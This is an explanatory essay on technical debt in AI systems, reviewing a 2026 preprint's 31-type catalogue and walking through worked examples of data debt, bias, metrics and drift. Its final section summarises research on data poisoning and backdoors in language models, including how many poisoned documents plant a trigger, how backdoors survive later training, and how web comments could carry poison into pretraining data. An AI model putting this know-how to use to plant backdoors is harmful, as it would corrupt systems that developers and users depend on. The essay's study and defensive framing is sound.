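# AI technical debt: its root causes, the safety and security risks it creates, and how to reduce it

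## Technical debt, and what changes when a system learns from data

Technical debt is a shortcut that saves effort now but makes later change or operation harder or riskier. AI technical debt is technical debt in a system that contains a learned model, a component whose behaviour comes from example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The shortcut may be in the data, the goal developers set for the model or the way they tested it, as well as in the code. Google engineers applied the term to machine learning in 2014 and 2015, and researchers have since named new varieties. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reviews 60 studies and counts 31 types. It sorts the types into seven classes by root cause, meaning the engineering or organisational condition from which a debt arises, and links them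 to 6 safety concerns and 12 security concerns.

Anyone who applies such a catalogue to a working system soon has to decide whether a particular fault counts as debt. That depends on the definition of technical debt, which has loosened a good deal since 1992.

### Principal and interest

Ward Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, described how a small team built software for managing short-term securities, growing it from a working prototype and rewriting the mature parts many times. He wrote that first-version code may work and please the customer, but too much of it makes a program impossible to master. He compared shipping such code to borrowing. A little debt speeds the work if the team soon repays it with a rewrite, but "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt". By the same analogy, planning a whole program in detail before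 writing any of it would be like paying in full up front.

Suppose a shop's billing program must charge sales tax. A programmer saves a day by typing the rate into the twelve places that need it instead of creating one setting that all twelve read. Creating the setting later would take two days, because someone would have to find and replace every copy. Those two days are the principal. Until then, each change in the tax rate takes half a day of searching for copies, which is the interest. After four changes, the shop has spent two days on interest and still needs two days for the repair.

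*Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering* (Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues, 2016) uses "principal" for two amounts that are separate in the example: the day saved at the start and the two days a repair would take now. The second is the one that matters to a team deciding what to fix. The paper also divides interest into recurring interest, such as the half-days of hunting, and accruing interest, which grows as programmers build new code on top of the old, such as a refunds module with a thirteenth copy of the rate.

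Technical debt incurs interest only when somebody changes the system. If the tax rate never changes, or the shop is about to replace the program, the twelve copies cause no extra work. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (Wiese, 2026) makes this point about old systems awaiting replacement. The guide, which draws on work with teams at three companies, adds that people discussing technical debt often forget the interest or find it hard to grasp.

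The definition of technical debt that most later authors cite comes from a seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. *Perspectives on managing technical debt*, by Izurieta, Ozkaya and colleagues, reports that thirty-three researchers, practitioners, students and tool vendors met there for five days in April 2016. The first of the definition's two sentences describes technical debt as a collection of design or implementation constructs that are "expedient in the short term" but can make future changes "more costly or impossible". The second calls the debt an actual or contingent liability (contingent meaning that it falls due only if some event occurs) and restricts its impact to "internal system qualities, primarily maintainability and evolvability".

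Writers on AI tend to quote only the first sentence of the definition. *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems* (Bogner, Verdecchia and Gerostathopoulos, 2021), a survey of 21 studies, does this. The omission matters for safety because the full definition limits debt to internal qualities of the software that make it hard to change. An injury to a pedestrian or an unfair refusal of a loan is therefore not technical debt, even where debt helped to cause it.

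### What learning from data adds

Training is the process in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a set of examples. Inference is using the trained model to make a prediction from new input. A data pipeline is the chain of programs that collects, cleans and reshapes data for training and inference. Deployment is putting the model into service, where people or other programs act on its predictions. Retraining is repeating the training on newer data, usually because conditions have changed since the old examples were collected.

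*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argues that machine learning systems have "a special capacity for incurring technical debt". They have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, as well as problems specific to machine learning. In many of these systems, only a tiny fraction of the code does any learning or prediction, and the rest is ordinary code.

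The argument for the extra problems starts from how programmers normally keep maintenance cheap. They divide a program into components with stated inputs and outputs, so that they can improve one component without disturbing the rest. But developers turn to machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the behaviour they want in program logic without depending on outside data. No complete statement of what the component should do exists to put at its boundary. Its behaviour depends on the data, and a change in the data can alter that behaviour while every line of code stays as it was. The debt therefore sits in the system as a whole, in the dependence of one model on another team's data or of one model on another's output. Tidying code and adding unit tests, which check single components, will not pay it down. (Sculley and colleagues also describe entanglement among a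 model's inputs and feedback loops between a model and its future data.)

The Google paper draws on experience at the company and reports no measurements. Later surveys give it less independent support than the number of citations suggests. Bogner and colleagues note that many of the 21 studies they reviewed build directly on it, and that most of the industrial ones come from very large firms. The mechanism is plausible for a small company with one model, but the Google paper offers no way to estimate how much it would cost such a company.

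One of the Google cases shows how this debt can stay hidden. A model takes a badly calibrated input signal from another system, and someone later corrects the signal. Suppose a delivery firm predicts icy roads from another team's temperature feed, which reads two degrees too high. During training, the model learns that ice begins when the feed shows 2°C, because the true temperature is then zero. Once the other team fixes the feed, the model predicts ice on roads that are two degrees above freezing.

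Nothing crashes, each reading is a sensible number in the right format, and the code passes its tests. The team that repaired the feed may not know that the model exists. Compilers can trace which pieces of code depend on which, but equivalent tools for data were far less common when Sculley and colleagues wrote. Unless the firm compares its predictions with actual road conditions, the first sign of trouble may be a run of complaints.

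The loan vocabulary still fits this case reasonably well. The shortcut was to use a live feed without controlling its changes. The principal is the work of keeping a fixed copy of the feed and checking each new version before the model receives it, and the interest includes the days engineers spend looking for the cause. But the wrong predictions also harm drivers and customers, who had no part in the decision to take the shortcut.

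### Harm with and without an attacker

These outside harms are classed as safety or security problems according to their origin. Tukur and colleagues define AI safety as assurance that a system operates reliably without causing unintended harm, and AI security as its protection against hostile threats, unauthorised access and malicious manipulation. A safety hazard is thus a condition in which the system can do harm without being attacked. A security vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to misuse or alter the system, or to extract something from it.

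A single technical debt can create both a safety risk and a security risk. The chapter *Technical Debt* in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine-learning products uses the example of small robots that carry food along pavements. The developers keep no record of successive versions of their training data, and one day the robots stop recognising dogs as obstacles. A contractor may have mislabelled a batch of pictures by accident, or somebody with access to the files may have done it on purpose. Deliberate mislabelling of this kind is data poisoning, in which an attacker places harmful examples in training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. In either case, the developers cannot compare the present data with last month's, so they can neither find the change nor restore the earlier data. A version history would let them do both, but it would not keep bad data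 out or show why the data changed. Whoever assesses the robots should record the missing version history as one debt and list the safety and security risks separately.

Tukur and colleagues add that a security breach can cause unsafe behaviour and that weak safety mechanisms give attackers an opening, so they treat safety and security together. They take this approach from AI TRiSM (AI trust, risk and security management), a governance framework that divides trust in an AI system into safety, security, fairness, reliability and transparency. They use the framework only as a "conceptual lens" for sorting debts by risk, and do not extend or test it.

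Tukur and colleagues define AI technical debt broadly, as a metaphor for "the typical quality concerns of suboptimal solutions" that enter an AI system while people build it. They present this sentence as a quotation from Bogner and colleagues, but it does not appear in the preprint of that paper, which uses the first sentence of the Dagstuhl definition instead. The Dagstuhl definition requires both a short-term gain and more expensive changes later, whereas a "suboptimal solution" need involve neither. Elsewhere, Tukur and colleagues mention hidden costs and risks from poor decisions, which restores the later cost but not the short-term gain.

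### How far the word "debt" reaches

In their Dagstuhl report, Avgeriou and colleagues warned that people might apply the term "technical debt" to anything detrimental in software or its development. *An Analysis of Technical Debt Management Through Resources Allocation Policies* (2016) likewise reports no consensus on which quality violations count and no established limits to the metaphor. In *Article Review*, the blogger laszlo makes a similar complaint about the Google paper. He argues that trouble between two models with different owners is not technical debt, because a company of more ordinary size could put both models under one owner.

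Applied to AI, the objection is that many entries in the catalogues lack some features of a loan. If a model treats one group of applicants worse than another because the historical data did, its developers may have used the only data available, without choosing a shortcut or saving any work. Nobody can estimate the work needed to repair the model either, because nobody knows before trying whether new data and retraining will remove the bias. The work needed to fix a known bug may be easy to estimate, but the bug isn't a debt if it makes no future change harder. Bogner and colleagues list "ethics debt" among four new types and apply it where developers neglected ethical concerns "deliberately or inadvertently". They also relied on their own interpretation to count passages that described a debt without using the word, so part of the growth in debt types comes from researchers' judgment.

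The weaker half of this objection is that nobody decided to take on the debt. Avgeriou and colleagues already accepted in 2016 that developers often take on debt unintentionally, and Fowler's web article *Technical Debt* sorts debts by whether the team acted deliberately and whether it was prudent or reckless. Suppose two teams copy each new model to their robots by hand. One knows that it is putting off automating the process, and the other has never heard of automating it. Both lose the same hours at every release and would need to do the same work to automate the process. Knowing whether a debt was intentional may help a manager prevent the next one, but it does not change the size of the existing debt. The missing price is harder to dismiss, because without it a team cannot compare fixing the problem now with fixing it later.

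Defenders of the wide usage answer that the label makes deferred costs visible to people who control budgets. The textbook chapter calls it "management-compatible language for software developers". Wiese suggests why such language might be needed. Business managers see the deadline pressure that produces debt and the delays and failures that follow, but not the debt that connects them. A model that gets worse without an error message is an extreme case of this problem. However, neither source measures whether the word persuades anybody. It can also mislead managers who take "debt" to mean a long, cheap loan. Fowler observes that teams that neglect internal quality to gain speed start losing time within weeks rather than months.

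Under the narrow view, a team lists an item as debt only if it can identify the shortcut, estimate the work needed to repair it, and point to extra work that continues until the repair. Bugs go in the bug tracker and bias goes in a risk register. The team can then rank the remaining items by comparing the continuing extra work (the interest) with the repair work (the principal). However, managers may then leave bias out when they allocate engineering time.

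On the broad view everything goes on the list, so the description of each item matters more. *Reframing Technical Debt*, the report by Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues on a second Dagstuhl meeting in November 2024, recommends that each item state how it hinders development and why the team incurred it. The report also questions whether any single number can represent debt. This doubt applies most to a mixed list, where a total that adds two days of tidying to an unfair credit model is meaningless. Wiese's distinction between a drawback and a risk, which is a drawback with a probability attached, helps in describing such items. The twelve copies of the tax rate are a drawback because they add work to every change. The unversioned training data are partly a risk, so their entry needs a likelihood and a description of the harm as well as the hours of repair.

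The broad list seems the better choice for a system that can hurt people, as long as it marks every item whose repair effort nobody can yet estimate. The first step for those items is a small investigation, such as a trial retraining on corrected data, to find out how much work the repair would take.

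## How the 31 types were found, and how to place a problem among them

An entry on a debt list is more useful if it names the cause, because the cause largely determines what the repair is and who has to make it. Tukur and colleagues offer 31 types in seven classes for naming causes. The labels come from a literature search followed by a good deal of human sorting, and both steps affect how much a team should trust them.

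### From 1,351 records to 31 types

Tukur and colleagues searched four databases (the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, Scopus and Springer) for papers that combined a term for AI, such as "machine learning", with a term for debt, such as "technical debt", "anti-patterns" or "smell" (programmers' slang for a sign of poor design). The searches returned 1,351 records, and removing 115 duplicates left 1,236. The researchers dropped 997 because the title or abstract was irrelevant or they could not get the full text. They read the remaining 239 in full and kept 60.

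Tukur and colleagues included English-language, peer-reviewed papers of more than three pages, published between 2015 (the year of the Google paper) and late 2025. Each paper had to discuss technical debt in AI systems explicitly and report original research, so reviews of other people's work did not qualify. The peer-review rule also excluded preprints. This probably left the largest gaps in the newest areas, such as systems built on large language models, where much of the work first appears as preprints. Tukur and colleagues leave the question of how well their types fit such systems to future research.

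The researchers derived the list of types from 60 papers using grounded theory, a method that builds categories from the texts themselves instead of starting from a ready-made list. The first step is open coding, in which a reader attaches a short label, called a code, to every passage that describes something of interest. Two of the researchers did this separately for all 60 papers, which produced 101 codes. In axial coding, the researchers compared the codes, merged those that described the same thing and worked out how the rest were related, which reduced the 101 codes to 31 types of debt. In selective coding, they arranged these types around one central idea, in this case root cause, which produced the seven classes.

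Suppose one paper describes a script that converts one library's output into the format another library expects, and a second describes adapters that programmers are afraid to change. Open coding might produce the labels "format converter" and "fragile adapter". Axial coding would merge the two into glue code, which is code that exists only to connect incompatible components. Selective coding would put glue code in the model and code class, because the shortcut is in how programmers connected the components.

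Each merge is a judgment, and other coders might have kept the converter and the adapter separate. The authors discussed their disagreements until everyone agreed, but they do not say how often the two coders agreed before those discussions. They report that no new debt concepts emerged after three rounds. That suggests the coders had found all they could in these 60 papers, though a different pair might not have arrived at 31 types.

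### What the counts measure

The table lists the seven classes, the most reported type in each, and how many of the 60 papers Tukur and colleagues count for that type.

| Class | Where the cause lies | Types | Most reported type | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and library | Control of data, pipelines and outside software | 4 | Data debt | 27 |
| Model and code | The way programmers wrote and connected the code | 10 | Glue code | 18 |
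| Algorithm | The objective, modelling choices and measure of success | 3 | Algorithm debt | 10 |
| Design and architecture | The system's structure and settings | 6 | Architectural debt | 13 |
| Operation and lifecycle | Requirements, releases, versions and known bugs | 5 | Requirement debt | 14 |
| Documentation and communication | What people wrote down or told one another | 2 | Documentation debt | 15 |
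| Testing and quality assurance | Missing or inadequate tests | 1 | Test debt | 17 |

Data debt, glue code and test debt are the types mentioned most often, appearing in 45%, 30% and 28% of the papers. These percentages don't measure how many systems have each debt, since an essay with one paragraph on glue code counts as much as a study that finds it in hundreds of projects. A hospital or a bank can therefore infer very little from them about how likely it is to have glue code, and nothing about the cost.

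The counts also depend on what researchers can easily study. Anyone can collect developers' comments from public code, but few outsiders can find out which departments of a bank use a model's output without telling the people who maintain it. Tukur and colleagues accept that a rarely reported debt may still be severe. They still conclude from the counts that data and code debts "dominate current AI development challenges", but a count of papers cannot show which debts dominate in practice.

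The number of types in a class does not show how important the class is. Testing has one type and model and code has ten, but test debt covers missing checks on single components, on whole systems, on fairness and on unusual inputs, which the coders could have made into four types. They divided code problems much more finely, often using distinctions that the Google engineers had already made.

### Discrepancies in the preprint

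The source lists raise a more serious doubt about the counts. Eleven of the works that Tukur and colleagues list as sources do not seem, from their titles, to be about AI systems. One is *Identifying self-admitted technical debt in issue tracking systems using machine learning*. (Self-admitted technical debt is debt that developers acknowledge, for instance in a comment reading "temporary fix".) Papers like this use machine learning to find debt, and the software they study may be of any kind. A search for "machine learning" together with "technical debt" will pick them up, but the review's own rules exclude them.

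Titles can mislead, and some of the eleven papers may include AI projects in their samples. But the ranking depends heavily on these papers. Without them, test debt falls from 17 papers to 10 and architectural debt from 13 to 5. Configuration debt (badly managed settings) keeps all 12 of its papers and moves up to third place. Build debt, which concerns the scripts that assemble a program for release, loses all three of its sources. Data debt and glue code stay first and second, with 25 and 14 papers. The top two places are therefore more reliable than the rest of the ranking.

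The sources also include reviews, which the rules exclude. One is *Comprehending the use of intelligent techniques to support technical debt management*, by Albuquerque and colleagues (reference 9 in the preprint). In their survey of earlier research, Tukur and colleagues place it among reviews that generally overlook the special features of AI systems. They then count it as a source for eight types of debt. Another source has "A systematic literature review" in its title.

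The same observation can be counted twice when the sources include reviews. One source, a 2019 review by Washizaki and colleagues, collected eight antipatterns, or poor solutions that recur across projects. According to Bogner and colleagues, seven of the eight came from the Google paper. Tukur and colleagues list both the Google paper and the Washizaki review under six types, including glue code, as if they were independent reports.

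The abstract calls the work a systematic review, but the method section follows guidelines for scoping reviews. Both kinds of review map what people have written on a subject, but a systematic review normally also judges how far each study can be trusted. Tukur and colleagues describe no such appraisal. They prioritized well-regarded journals and conferences instead, so a conceptual essay from a good conference counts as much as a careful measurement.

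The preprint has several other minor errors. One sentence refers to 32 types, but the table has 31. The related-work section mentions 16 guidelines, but the rest of the preprint has 34, presumably because the lower figure was left over from an earlier draft. The search string printed for the ACM database has "dl" (for deep learning) instead of "td" (for technical debt). If the authors ran the search that way, it would have returned irrelevant papers on deep learning but missed few relevant ones, since papers on technical debt almost always spell the term out. The count for ethical debt is six papers, but only four are listed. Ethical debt ranks low with either number, and the counts for the other 30 types match their lists.

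Matching a type in the catalogue to its remedies takes more care, and it is safer to go by the debt's description than by its name. The table of security guidelines lists self-admitted debt, which is not one of the 31 types. It also separates "unstable data dependencies" from data debt, whereas the frequency table combines them. For one guideline, on cleaning inputs to stop attacks, the list of debts has a note beside it that reads "not sure double check".

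Tukur and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed work outside their four databases and that selecting and coding papers by hand could have introduced bias. They consider their placement of some rarely reported types provisional, including correction cascades, in which repairing one part of a system causes faults in another. They note that the field has no standard way to measure how severe an AI debt is.

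### Other ways of sorting the same debts

Bogner and colleagues arrived at a much shorter list in 2021 because they began from existing catalogues of debt in ordinary software, which sort debts by what is deficient, such as code, tests or documentation. They added a new type only when it appeared in an AI system and they could not trace it to an established one. They found twelve established types and four new ones: data, model, configuration and ethics debt.

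Bogner and colleagues kept their 72 antipatterns on a separate list. That list includes correction cascades, which Tukur and colleagues count as a type of debt. Much of the difference between 16 types and 31 therefore comes from how the researchers distinguished debts from antipatterns, and it does not mean that the number of ways to get into debt doubled in five years. The established names had also shifted in meaning by 2021. In 37 of the 61 cases where Bogner and colleagues found an established type in a paper, the term had an altered or wider sense. Test debt, for example, sometimes included missing tests of data.

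Moreschini, Arvanitou and colleagues searched more widely for *The Evolution of Technical Debt from DevOps to Generative AI*, including industry web pages as well as research papers. They kept 62 of 894 works, 19 from academia and 43 from industry. (Their abstract gives the total as 61.) Forty-four of the 62 are about building AI systems, and the rest are about using AI to write software.

Two people screened each work, and the review reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.87 for titles and abstracts and 0.79 for full texts. These figures measure agreement on which works to include, not on which type of debt to assign to each work. Moreschini and colleagues also merged fewer types. Their chart has separate entries for "feature debt" and "ML feature debt", and for "architectural TD" and "architectural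 debt".

The three reviews differ most on infrastructure, meaning the computers, release tools and monitoring on which a model runs. Bogner and colleagues found infrastructure debt in 12 of their 21 studies, more than any other established type. Moreschini and colleagues found it in 23 of the 44 sources on building AI systems, where it also ranked first. Tukur and colleagues found what they call process/infrastructure debt in 3 of 60 papers.

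Part of the gap comes from labelling. Bogner and colleagues count complicated collections of AI pipelines as infrastructure, while Tukur and colleagues put tangled pipelines in the data and library class as a separate type, the pipeline jungle. But the nine papers on pipeline jungles and the three on infrastructure make up only 12 of the 60, still far below half. The choice of sources probably explains some of the rest. People from industry helped to write 13 of the 21 studies in the 2021 review and supplied most of the material for Moreschini and colleagues, and people who have to keep a system running are likely to write about its infrastructure.

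Such counts depend on what writers call debt, as data debt shows. Moreschini and colleagues expected changing data to be among the three most common challenges in their sources, but it was not. They suggest that writers may regard trouble with data as an ordinary part of machine learning rather than as debt. If so, a count of papers about debt will understate how common data problems are.

Sorting problems by what is deficient is practical because a team can usually see what that is. If the tests are poor, the problem is test debt. Sorting by cause takes more investigation but does more to prevent the problem from recurring. For example, tests may be poor because nobody clearly specified what the model should do, in which case writing more tests will not help much until the specification improves.

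### Placing a problem by its cause

The seven classes indicate where a cause lies, not why somebody took the shortcut, so a tight deadline can produce debt in any of them. They also overlap. Tukur and colleagues give examples of data debt and cultural debt that both arise when a data format changes and another part of the system isn't updated to match. In the example of data debt, a financial institution renames fields in its transaction records without tracking the change, and its fraud detector begins to flag honest customers. In the example of cultural debt, which belongs to the documentation and communication class, a machine-learning team changes the format of a model's inputs without telling the data engineers, whose pipeline keeps producing the old format.

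The delivery robots whose developers kept no versions of the training data are just as hard to place. The description of data debt mentions datasets that change "without proper versioning", while versioning debt, in the operation class, also covers datasets. Comparing a new problem with the nearest example will therefore give different answers to different people. A short investigation works better:

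1. Describe what the system did and when it began, leaving out any guess about the cause.
2. Change one thing at a time until the trouble stops. Restore last month's data, for instance, or go back to the previous code, or retrain the model with a different objective.
3. Ask which shortcut left that thing in its faulty state. Go back only as far as a decision that the team could make differently next time.
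4. Choose the class that fits the decision, and then the type. If the trouble needed two separate shortcuts, make two entries and link them.

Step 3 has a limit because almost any fault eventually leads back to a failure to communicate. Without the limit, most of the list would end up under communication. In the fraud case, restoring the old field names stops the false alarms. If the institution had no automatic check on the format of incoming records, the missing check is the shortcut and the item is data debt. If a check raised a warning but nobody knew which team should receive it, the item belongs under communication.

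Bias is harder to place, because a change to the data and a change to the objective can have the same effect. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 applicants, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and training can produce either of two models. Model A misjudges 45 majority applicants and 40 minority applicants, 85 in all. Model B misjudges 63 majority applicants and 25 minority applicants, 88 in all. If the objective is as few errors as possible, training will produce A, which misjudges 40% of the minority.

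The lender could change the objective so that each group's error rate counts equally. Model A then averages 22.5% and model B 16%, so training chooses B. Or the lender could keep the original objective and collect records of 800 more minority applicants. At the same error rates, A would make 405 errors and B 288, so training would again choose B. Since either change works, the experiment in step 2 cannot identify the cause, and the lender has to ask which shortcut it took.

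If the records are accurate and minority applicants are a tenth of the total, the shortcut was to train the model to minimize the total number of errors. The item then belongs in the algorithm class, where Tukur and colleagues put a similar loan model. The item is data debt if the lender left out branches whose records it could have used, or if the records are wrong, for example because they mark creditworthy people as bad risks after staff unfairly refused them. Equal weighting would not help if the records are wrong, because it would only teach the model to reproduce the unfair refusals more accurately. If problems are classified by cause, one of the examples given for ethical debt, a healthcare system with racial bias "due to lack of diverse data", also looks like data debt.

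A poor metric is easy to confuse with a poor test. A metric is the number developers use to judge a model, and a test can only reveal failures on the kinds of cases it contains. Suppose a hospital tries a model on 1,000 scans, ten of which show a disease. The model finds two of the ten and raises no false alarms, so it is right about 992 scans (the 990 healthy ones and two diseased ones), an accuracy of 99.2%.

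The hospital should start by calculating the share of diseased patients that the model found, because this uses the same scans and takes almost no extra work. The share is 20%, so the existing scans were enough to reveal the failure, and the item is a poor metric, which belongs in the algorithm class. Adding another thousand similar scans and calculating accuracy again would still hide the failure. But if the 1,000 scans include no children, no metric calculated from them can show how the model performs on children, and the item is test debt.

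The cause may also lie earlier, in the requirements. Tukur and colleagues describe a healthcare model that developers trained for accuracy before anyone told them that missed cases mattered most. They call this requirement debt and put it in the operation class. The hospital can find the cause by checking what it asked for. If it told the developers that missed cases were worse than false alarms, they chose the wrong metric. If it didn't, the missing requirement is the earlier cause.

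Conflicts between libraries can fall into at least three classes. Suppose a photo-sorting service trains its model with PyTorch but prepares the pictures with TensorFlow, another toolkit for building neural networks, and the service fails after an update. If it works once the engineers rebuild it with the exact library versions on the developers' machines, the fault was a release file that did not specify those versions, which is build debt in the operation class.

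If the toolkits still clash, the engineers should find out why the service has two of them. Perhaps somebody copied an old TensorFlow script to save time, and rewriting it in PyTorch would end the conflict. This is scattered use of libraries, in the data and library class. Or the service may store its models in a format that only an old version of one toolkit can read, and several other components may be built around that format. Tukur and colleagues call this compatibility debt and attribute it to architecture, because fixing it means converting or retraining models and changing the components that load them.

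The last two classes are hard to separate because choosing a toolkit is a decision about both libraries and design. A team that cannot agree on the class can still list the components the repair would change, and it needs that list anyway to estimate the principal.

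## Debts in data, pipelines and libraries

The data and library class has four types of debt. Data debt is poor control of the data a model learns from or receives as input. A pipeline jungle is a data pipeline that has grown by additions until nobody can follow it. The other two involve outside software. One is the scattered use of several machine-learning toolkits, and the other is packages the system no longer needs.

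Research on these four debts is uneven. Bogner and colleagues found data debt in 16 of the 21 studies they reviewed, more than any other type. The review by Tukur and colleagues has only three papers on unneeded packages and two on scattered toolkits, so the case against those debts rests mostly on reasoning about how software works rather than on observed damage.

### Data debt

The usual shortcut is to read another system's output without agreeing on what it should contain, as with the delivery firm's temperature feed. Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues (2018), in *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning*, drew on seven company projects and observed that pipelines often add fields, drop them or fall out of use. One project detected payments made with stolen cards at a gaming company. A small team built the models and handed the results to a different department, which connected them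 to the payment system. The paper doesn't report that either group missed a format change, but one easily could in such an arrangement.

Tukur and colleagues give the example of a financial institution that renames fields in its transaction records, but they don't explain how a new name leads to false alarms. Suppose a bank handles 16,000 card payments a day, 80% domestic and 20% foreign, and its model has learned that foreign payments are more often fraudulent. The program that prepares payments for the model reads a field called "merchant country". The payments team renames this field "shop country" and introduces the new format on some terminals first, so 5,000 of the day's payments arrive with the new name.

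The preparation program finds nothing under the old name. Years ago, a programmer set it to treat a missing country as foreign, in case of an occasional faulty record, so it now marks all 5,000 payments as foreign, although 4,000 are domestic. The model then receives 8,800 payments marked domestic (55%) and 7,200 marked foreign (45%). Nothing crashes, because every input is valid. If the model flags 1% of legitimate domestic payments and 6% of legitimate foreign ones, false alarms rise from about 320 a day to about 520.

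Retraining on these records would create the opposite problem. Suppose 1% of foreign payments and 0.1% of domestic ones are fraudulent. In correct records, 32 of the 3,200 foreign payments are fraudulent. In the misread records, 36 of the 7,200 payments marked foreign are fraudulent, or 0.5%. A model trained on them would underestimate the risk of foreign payments by half and let more fraud through. Restoring the old field name would stop the misreading, but the bank would also have to correct the stored records and retrain the model.

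Typical signs of data debt are a sudden rise in missing or default values, and complaints that begin the day another team releases something. Bogner and colleagues found that duplicate records, missing values, and values stored in the wrong type or format each appeared in four studies. The simplest check, run before the model uses the data, compares the names, types and permitted values of incoming fields with a written list. This would have caught the renamed field on the first payment, but it would miss a change of meaning under the same name, such as a switch from pounds to pence in the amount field.

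Some data debt cannot be repaired. Bogner and colleagues mention premature aggregation, in which a team stores summaries and discards the original records. If the bank keeps only daily totals for each customer, nobody can later recover how many payments a customer made in an hour, even if that number would help detect fraud.

### Measuring drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between those data and the right answer. The population stability index measures the first of these changes. It compares the share of records in each category now (the live share) with the share in an earlier period (the reference share):

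index = sum over categories of (live share − reference share) × ln(live share / reference share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For the bank's payments, the calculation is:

| Category | Reference share | Live share | Difference | ln(live / reference) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.25 | −0.375 | 0.094 |
| Foreign | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.25 | +0.811 | 0.203 |

The products add up to about 0.30, above the customary alarm level of 0.25, which does not reflect the consequences of a wrong prediction. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a fall in one category cannot cancel a rise in another. For a numerical field, such as payment amount, the team first divides the values into bands and treats each band as a category.

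Most of the index's blind spots arise because it depends only on the shares. If criminals switch from foreign to domestic payments while customers shop as before, the shares hardly change, but what the model learned about fraud is out of date. The index also stays at zero if a faulty program gives each payment the country of the next one in the file, because this makes many records wrong without changing the totals.

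Changes in small groups barely affect the index. If a rare kind of payment becomes five times as common, growing from 0.1% to 0.5% of the total, the index is about 0.006. The number of records doesn't affect the index, so 11 domestic payments out of 20 produce the same alarm as 11,000 out of 20,000, although the result from the smaller sample could easily be due to chance. If a category's reference share is zero, the formula divides by zero. This would happen if the bank's program marked missing countries as "unknown" and the earlier records had no such value.

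An alarm also doesn't show what caused the change. A holiday season could raise the share of foreign payments to 45% without any fault in the data. To find the cause, the bank would have to check a sample of the payments marked foreign. In this example, it would soon find payments to domestic shops among them.

### Missing provenance and poisoned data

Provenance is the record of where each item in a dataset came from and what has happened to it since. A team that doesn't keep this record saves work while collecting data, but makes data poisoning easier to carry out and harder to undo.

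Some public image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. An attacker who buys one of the addresses can replace the picture that the compilers of the list saw. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites earlier work to put the cost of poisoning 0.01% of one such dataset, LAION-400M, at about $60 for roughly 40,000 pictures. A digital fingerprint of each file, taken when the compilers made the list, would expose the replacement.

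The main evidence on language models comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. It tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data or only a fixed number of documents. The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

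The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran every combination three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

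The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers judged success by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is and is high for gibberish. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably damaged text, and the successful backdoors produced rises of more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for that model would mean 260 million tokens. Adding clean data therefore gave no protection against a fixed number of poisoned documents.

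Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They also trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Additional training on clean data slowly weakened that backdoor.

Later experiments support the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but they do not support 250 as a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs in which a model with 4 billion parameters was fine-tuned, meaning that it was trained further on a smaller dataset. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough to create a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. The models,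 triggers and behaviours all differed, so a team cannot treat any of these numbers as a safe limit for its own data.

The evidence also conflicts on whether later training removes a backdoor. In the *Sequential Data Poisoning* experiments, clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) instead planted backdoors during the original training by poisoning 0.1% of the data. One of its two designs survived three stages of clean training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while the other produced a much weaker backdoor. Later training may help, but a team that doesn't know its data's history can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor.

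All of these experiments put the poison directly into the training data. A real attacker would first have to get it there. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of doing this through public website comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They scanned 181,857 pages and found comments on 3.4%. They simulated the remaining steps to avoid harming real sites. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% survived when software converted the pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that dataset builders use. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimated chance of 0.13% per page.

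At that rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to place 250 documents. The true number may be higher, because the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, while some sites require a login or remove suspicious posts. Even so, 0.13% is about twice the share of Wikipedia pages in one large open dataset. Online advertisements did not work, because their content did not appear in the extracted text.

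Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival. Clean instruction training (practice at following requests) reduced the resulting bias, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. *Agentic Backdoors*, however, suggests that larger models retain a rare trigger better. Both results may be right, because ordinary training conversations can correct a general preference but are unlikely to include a secret trigger.

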